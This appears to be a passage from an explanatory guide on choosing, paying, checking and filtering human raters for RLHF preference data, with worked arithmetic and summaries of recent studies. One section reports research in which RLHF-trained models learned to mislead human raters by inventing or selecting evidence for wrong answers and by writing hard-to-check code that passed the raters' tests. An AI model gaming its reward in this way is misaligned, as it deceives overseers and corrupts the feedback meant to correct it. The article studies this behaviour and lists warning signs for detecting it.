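An expert who somehow knew exactly how people split on every item could do better than this. Even so, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three public preference datasets, telling careful raters from careless ones would require inspecting 100 to 500 items per rater. They assume that a rater judges 1,000 items a week. A company that could afford to have experts inspect hundreds of those items could hire the experts as raters instead, but it would then have to work out how to check the experts. On a fourth dataset, where most preferences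 were clear, far fewer inspected items were enough.

Repeating comparisons is cheaper, but at $15 each, 70 repeats for each of the 30 doctors in the earlier design would still cost $31,500, almost half the budget.

The method also relies heavily on careless raters choosing at random. Someone who always prefers the longer reply will give the same answer twice, and so may someone who pastes both replies into a chatbot. Swapping the order of the replies the second time catches a rater who always clicks on the left, but not the other two. A doctor who follows an old dosing guideline will give the same wrong answer each time. Repeats therefore test attention. Developers can use them for questions of taste, where they have few other checks, but gold questions are better for questions of fact.

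### Paying raters for informative agreement

Peer prediction uses other raters' answers instead of an answer key. Paying people simply to agree would reward everyone for marking everything safe, so the method subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway:

score = agreement on the same item − agreement on unrelated items

Suppose two labels are equally common and two raters are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. On the same item, they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. One rater's answer on one item matches the other's answer on a different item half the time. Each rater's score is the difference, 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Someone who always answers "first" or flips a coin agrees with the other rater half the time in both comparisons and scores zero. A rater who takes less care and is right only 65% of the time, halfway between chance and 80%, scores 0.09 and earns half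 the pay.

This fails if raters can agree without judging the items. If both copy the same AI's answers, they always agree on the same item and agree half the time on different items. They score 0.50, almost three times as much as the honest pair, without communicating. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a partial remedy in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The company gets its own answers from an AI and, for the subtraction, picks an unrelated item to which the AI gave the same answer. The copiers then agree on the unrelated items too, so their score falls to zero.

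| Pair of raters | Ordinary score | Score with the AI's answer held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, each right 80% of the time | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Both copy the same AI answers | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always answer "first" | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 0.12 for the honest pair holds if the AI is also right 80% of the time and makes its errors independently. The pair loses some credit because the AI's answer already contains part of what they know.

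The remedy works less well if raters use a different AI from the company's, because the two models' answers won't match exactly. Zhang and colleagues tested five models on two sets of subjective labels. When the raters and the company used the same model, people's answers still had more in common with each other than the AI's did, so the method could detect simulated cheats who copied or guessed on some items. But the AI's answers still had something in common even after the adjustment, so the method can't reliably catch someone who works out an honest answer and then blends it with the AI's. A shared habit, such as choosing the longer reply, causes the same problem as a shared AI, and a company could try holding length fixed in the same way.

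Peer prediction can also penalize the best rater. In the earlier example, four of the five doctors follow an old guideline on 20% of the items. If the two labels are equally common, each of the four scores 0.42 when paired with another of them. The doctor who knows the new guideline scores 0.22 and could almost double that by knowingly giving wrong answers. A company can reduce the damage by sending some of the disagreements to a senior specialist and paying dissenters generously when they turn out to be right.

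The mix of easy and hard items a rater gets also distorts pay. Ruth and Omar are equally good raters, but if each were paired with an equally good colleague, Ruth would score 0.33 on her easy items and Omar 0.12 on his hard ones. Zhang and colleagues assume that every rater's questions come from the same distribution, which is another reason to assign items at random.

Written answers need a different measure of agreement, because two people rarely write the same sentence. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. One model predicts a second model's answer, with and without seeing a third model's answer. If the third model's answer improves the prediction, it contained relevant information. A company might be able to score raters' written reasons in the same way.

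### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters care more about how the chatbot behaves than about the fee. Suppose three people score a pair of replies from −3 to +3, and their honest scores are −1, 0 and +2. The average is 0.33. If the third rater exaggerates to +3, the average rises to 0.67, which is closer to what that rater wants.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting. Taking the median, or middle score, is strategyproof here. The median is 0 whether the third rater gives +2 or +3, and the rater could change it only by giving a score below 0, which would make the result worse for them. But the median also doesn't reflect sincere strong feelings. NVIDIA averages the three closest scores out of five, which discards many extreme scores, but a rater can still gain by exaggerating modestly.

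Majority voting on a single pair is strategyproof too, since a rater who votes for the reply they think is worse can only help it win. But a reward model generalises from each vote to other prompts, so a rater who thinks chatbots give too many warnings might vote against a warning they find useful in order to discourage warnings on other prompts. No rule for counting votes on one pair can prevent this.

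Gold questions won't catch this rater, because they read carefully and get the clear cases right. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Hao and Duan in which raters misreport to pull the combined answer their way, while the company tries to learn over many rounds which rater is most accurate. Learning who is accurate works better for questions of fact than for matters of taste, where no later evidence shows who was right. A simpler protection is to limit how much of the data comes from any one person. If 30 raters share the work equally, one who misreports every time affects about 3% of it, but a specialist who rates all the liver prompts can steer everything the chatbot learns about livers from the ratings.

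### Raters whose judgement drifts

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that long exposure to distressing material may gradually lead even honest raters to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support over replies that also suggest a next step. The paper has no data from real raters and relies on evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, who often work for the same vendors under similar conditions.

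Its arithmetic shows why a small shift could matter. Suppose raters are in this state for 20% of their judgements, and it raises the chance that they pick the more soothing reply by 15 percentage points. Overall, the soothing reply then wins 53% of the time instead of 50%, and the reward model scores it ln(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12 higher. Training then multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving that reply by

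e^(0.12 / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. This is the theoretical best response to the reward, and real training may not reach it.

Hiring more raters doesn't remove the shift, because the shift affects their average judgement. If raters at the same site also tend to shift together, they provide less information than the same number of independent raters would. By the paper's calculation, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are worth about 48 independent raters. Checks based on agreement can miss the problem entirely, because raters who shift together still agree.

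To detect drift in raters' judgements during a shift, a developer needs to record who made each judgement, when, and what that person had rated beforehand. It should give the same comparisons to some randomly chosen raters at the start of a shift and to others at the end. Otherwise, a change in the prompts could look like a change in the raters. Detecting a 15-point change from 50% would take about 170 judgements at the start and 170 at the end, which can come from many different people. If the drift is real, shorter sessions and less distressing material might improve both the data and the raters' working conditions.

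## Checking whether the selection improved the model

To find out whether choosing careful, well-paid raters was worthwhile, a developer has to train models on different people's ratings and compare the results, because such raters don't guarantee a better model.

Suppose a developer has 30 doctors and wants to know whether to keep only the ten who seem best. A fair test takes six steps:

1. Write down the selection rule and the measure of success before seeing any results.
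2. Have every doctor rate the same prompts and replies, so that no group's data covers harder or more useful cases.
3. Build three training sets: the ratings of the ten selected doctors, the ratings of ten drawn at random, and everyone's ratings.
4. Train the same starting model in the same way on each set. Repeat the training several times, because results vary from run to run.
5. Test the models on new prompts whose answers came from somewhere else, such as an exam key, a lab result or specialists outside the 30.
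6. Compare the results by topic as well as overall.

Comparing the selected ten with the random ten shows whether the rule finds good raters, since both groups supply the same amount of data. Comparing the selected ten with all 30 doctors shows whether dropping the other 20 improved the model despite leaving it with fewer ratings.

The developer should first check that the groups differ in skill. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, and the other crowdworkers 69.0%. Comparing a model trained on one group with a model trained on the other would not have shown whether expertise helps.

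The test also needs a lot of items. Suppose that on 20% of items, one model is right and the other wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in accuracy, the developer needs about

7.84 × 0.20 / 0.03² ≈ 1,700 items

In the earlier design, three senior specialists settled each answer for a total of $150, so 1,700 answers would cost about $255,000, nearly four times that design's budget. With only 160 questions, the developer could detect only differences of about ten points or more. Questions that already have a trusted answer are therefore very valuable.

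### Why raters shouldn't judge their own model

Having the selected raters judge the finished models gives a nearly meaningless result, though it is much cheaper. Suppose two groups of raters compare pairs of replies and disagree on 20% of the pairs. A reward model trained on either group matches that group's choices on 90% of new pairs. Where the groups agree, they are right 95% of the time.

| Who decides the right answers | Model trained on group A | Model trained on group B |
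|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 74% |
| Group B | 74% | 90% |
| An independent source, if A is right in three-quarters of the disagreements | 83% | 75% |
| An independent source, if B is right in three-quarters of the disagreements | 75% | 83% |

Each group's model wins by 16 points when that group is the judge, even if the group is usually wrong when the two disagree.

A judge from outside both groups can still favour one of them. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each comparison. On the 2,885 comparisons where the members of each pair agreed with each other, the experts and the crowdworkers picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Three AI judges agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by about 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who used one of these judges to compare expert-trained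 and crowd-trained models might therefore give the crowd-trained model an unfair advantage.

Experts don't always agree on the answer either. The two experts who judged each MultiPref comparison gave different verdicts half the time, and GDPval's experienced graders agreed only 71% of the time.

The winner of a comparison can even depend on who judges it. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), people compared passages by human writers and by AI. Experts preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time, while lay readers had no clear preference. Lay readers often praised text that flowed well or was easy to follow, while experts looked for precise observations about a character. A developer has to decide whose opinion counts before running such a test, because the results can't be used to make that choice.

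### Comparing experts, crowds and AI by results

Few published studies run this kind of test in full, and the closest ones mostly train models to classify text rather than to chat.

Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had four sources label the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. The easier task was to say which aspects, such as food or service, a sentence praised or criticised. The harder one also required marking the exact words. Two experts separately labelled 924 other sentences for testing. The table shows results for one language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Agreement and the model's score are both F1 out of 100.

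| Who labelled the training sentences | Agreement, easier task | Model's score, easier task | Agreement, harder task | Model's score, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79.0 | 85.6 | 32.4 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63.4 | 85.7 | 50.5 | 69.3 |
| An AI model, run five times | 97.2 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 66.2 |
| One expert | – | 86.4 | – | 71.5 |

The source of the labels hardly mattered on the easier task, but on the harder one, a model trained on the expert's labels scored six points higher than one trained on the crowd's. Agreement between labels was a poor predictor of model performance. The AI's labels were almost perfectly consistent with each other, yet they produced a slightly worse model than the labels from the students, two of whom had misread the instructions.

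The expert's advantage is uncertain because few of the differences were statistically significant. The expert had also helped curate the original dataset, so may have shared the test-setters' habits about which words to mark. On the harder task, AI labels beat the expert's in one case, when the team used them as examples for Gemma, the model that had produced them. Donhauser and colleagues think that using the same model for both probably explains the result.

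Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared crowdworkers with GPT-5.2 at spotting hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They trained four small classifiers on 3,800 comments labelled by either the crowdworkers or GPT-5.2. Three of the classifiers did about as well with GPT-5.2's labels as with the crowdworkers', and the fourth did better. The same six crowdworkers also supplied the test answers, which should have favoured the classifiers trained on their labels. This makes GPT-5.2's result more convincing than it would be if GPT-5.2 had supplied the test answers.

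Three of the four classifiers also scored higher overall when trained on about 25,000 AI labels, which cost $28, than when trained on 3,800 crowd labels, which cost $316. But the overall scores did not reflect two problems. GPT-5.2 labeled comments about border control hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did. Classifiers trained on its labels were also more confident when wrong, with confidence above 90% in 11–30% of their errors, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on people's labels. A platform that sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would miss more of these classifiers' errors.

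In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies on gender-related subjects, then trained seven chatbots on the ratings. An AI judge, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time, scored the results. The table shows how much less toxic the chatbots became with different ways of handling disagreement among the raters.

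| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

The last row is a partly unfair comparison, because requiring full agreement left only about 260 of 1,761 replies. But averaging worked much better than majority voting, even though both give one number per reply, so the amount of data can't explain everything. Developers should test filters that remove dissenting ratings, such as NVIDIA's, before relying on them.

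Ali and colleagues also compared groups of raters, using the same number of ratings from each. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. This shows that the choice of raters affects the model, but not that liberals are better raters. Conservatives had rated the same replies higher for emotional awareness than liberals had, so the AI judge's scores depend on whose standard it applied.

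Other tests have reliable answers to check against, but their raters are simulated. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) had an AI write feedback on mathematics answers in the style of either a professional reviewer or an ordinary user. The model trained on user-style feedback was 2.5 points less accurate than the one trained on professional-style feedback, but still 5.8 points more accurate than the starting model. Ghiasvand and colleagues gained an average of five points by estimating each rater's expertise, but they simulated the raters' errors.

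People and AI can also share the labeling. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that using human labels to correct the AI's bias works better than mixing human and AI labels.

These results suggest that expertise matters most on hard tasks and that AI can often replace ordinary crowdworkers. None of these studies trained two versions of the same chatbot, one on specialists' preferences and one on ordinary raters', and then checked both against trusted answers. A developer deciding whether to pay doctors $150 an hour would have to run that test itself.

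### Cleaning the data or changing its values

Removing raters may remove errors or opinions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts and shifted average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Their data came from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, who had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, most of them deliberately borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes and calculated, for each rater and theme,

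inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

They split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew panels of five from each, and compared their verdicts with those of panels drawn from all raters. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to come from adding these, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. If so, removing the less consistent raters would have flipped only 11.3% of verdicts. The 13 points is the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so removing one half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

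These changes are still large, and they go in one direction because the more consistent raters judged prompts to be more harmful. Some of the inconsistency is clearly error. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

But the formula can also penalise experts for reading carefully. Suppose the prompts are split equally between self-harm and privacy. Iris gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 30. Paul gives 90 to a request for ways to self-harm and 20 to a question about keeping a teenager safe, and makes similar distinctions about privacy. Iris has an inconsistency of zero and Paul of about one, so the filter keeps Iris and drops Paul. If dangerous and harmless requests are equally common, Iris also has the higher average, 60 against 55. This could explain some of the difference between the halves.

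Whether to remove Paul depends on which of Coyne's three roles the ratings serve. A company could reasonably drop a rater for repeatedly misapplying its policy, but not a member of a public panel for giving unexpected answers. Li and colleagues treat disagreement about harm as information to keep.

A developer can audit a filter as follows:

1. Keep the removed ratings, with a note of which rule removed each person.
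2. Remove the same number of raters at random, many times, and count how many verdicts flip. On a prompt that 55% of people consider harmful, two random panels of five reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time.
3. Count the flips in each direction. If nearly all go from "safe" to "harmful", the filter has made the standard stricter.
4. Compare the people removed with those kept, by speciality, language, background and the prompts they handled.
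5. Show some of the flipped items to people outside both groups, without either verdict. For a factual question, use specialists. For a question of values, use a representative panel and report how it split.

Repeating identical items is a fairer test of consistency than comparing different prompts on one theme. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats. By the earlier calculation, identifying someone who is careless on a fifth of the work takes about 70 repeats, so 20 can reveal only serious problems.

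Even attentive people change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply only 68% of the time. The team therefore tested its models only on comparisons that showed a strong preference. This gives steadier answers, but the test no longer covers weak preferences.

### When the model is better than its raters

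Selecting the best available raters doesn't help if the model is already more accurate than they are. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and a rater 85% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree on 18.5% of questions, and the model is right in 77% of those disagreements. If the developer always sides with the rater, the model's accuracy falls to 85%.

According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and only the highest-quality human judgements can improve them further.

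Models can also learn to exploit what raters overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models that are now far out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People judged output from each model before and after its RLHF training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

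| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, using ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, using votes from a public chatbot site | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, using two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers barely became more accurate, but people approved more of them. On the reading task, the model learned to invent or select evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, it wrote tangled code that was hard to check. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

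Better recruitment or pay might not have prevented this. The raters had relevant experience, earned more for correct judgements and worked at least as hard on the answers the models gave after training, but most of them made more mistakes on those answers. Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability or give them more time, so true specialists might have been harder to mislead. When the team rewarded correct answers instead of answers that only looked correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

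More recent work shows that style still affects both reward models and voters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases when choosing between two replies that differed in features such as length. In *RSI Arena* (2026), where people voted between models' replies, one model led another by 93 rating points, but the two were level after an adjustment for length and formatting.

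### What a computer can check

Developers can avoid raters' weaknesses when a computer can check the result. They can run tests on a program, compare a mathematics answer with the known one, or have a proof checker verify each step of a formal proof. The reward then comes from the check instead of a rater's judgement. A proof checker works even when no available rater could follow the proof.

The check has to cover what the developer wants. Wen and colleagues rewarded a programming model for passing two simple tests, and it learned to write programs that failed harder ones. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to make sure the statement means what the mathematician intended. Experts in these fields therefore spend less time rating answers and more time writing problems, tests and formal statements.

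Most other work has no such check. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) predicts that expert supervision of such tasks will become more expensive as models' answers get more complex. It trained a reward model on an expert's written comments on answers, which gave nearly all the benefit of ordinary expert supervision with as little as a twentieth of the expert input. However, the "expert" was another language model, and human experts may be less predictable.

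Questions of value, such as how cautious a chatbot should be, also still require human judgement. Even a model with more medical knowledge than any doctor can't determine from medical facts alone how much risk patients should be free to take.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Approval rises, but accuracy on trusted answers doesn't | The model is learning to persuade raters |
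| The selected raters' model wins only when those raters judge it | The test is circular |
| Randomly chosen raters produce an equally good model | The selection rule isn't finding better raters, or the test is too small |
| Agreement rises after filtering, but the model doesn't improve | The filter removed hard items or useful dissent |
| Filtering moves most verdicts in the same direction | The filter changed the standard as well as removing errors |
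| The overall score rises, but the score on one subject falls | The filter may have removed the specialists in that subject |
| A model's lead disappears after an adjustment for length and formatting | Raters were rewarding style |
| The reward model prefers a padded version of the same answer | The chatbot will probably learn to pad |
| The model makes more of its errors with high confidence | Reviewers who see only uncertain cases will miss them |
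| Raters are usually wrong when they disagree with the model | The task needs better experts, more time per item or a computer check |
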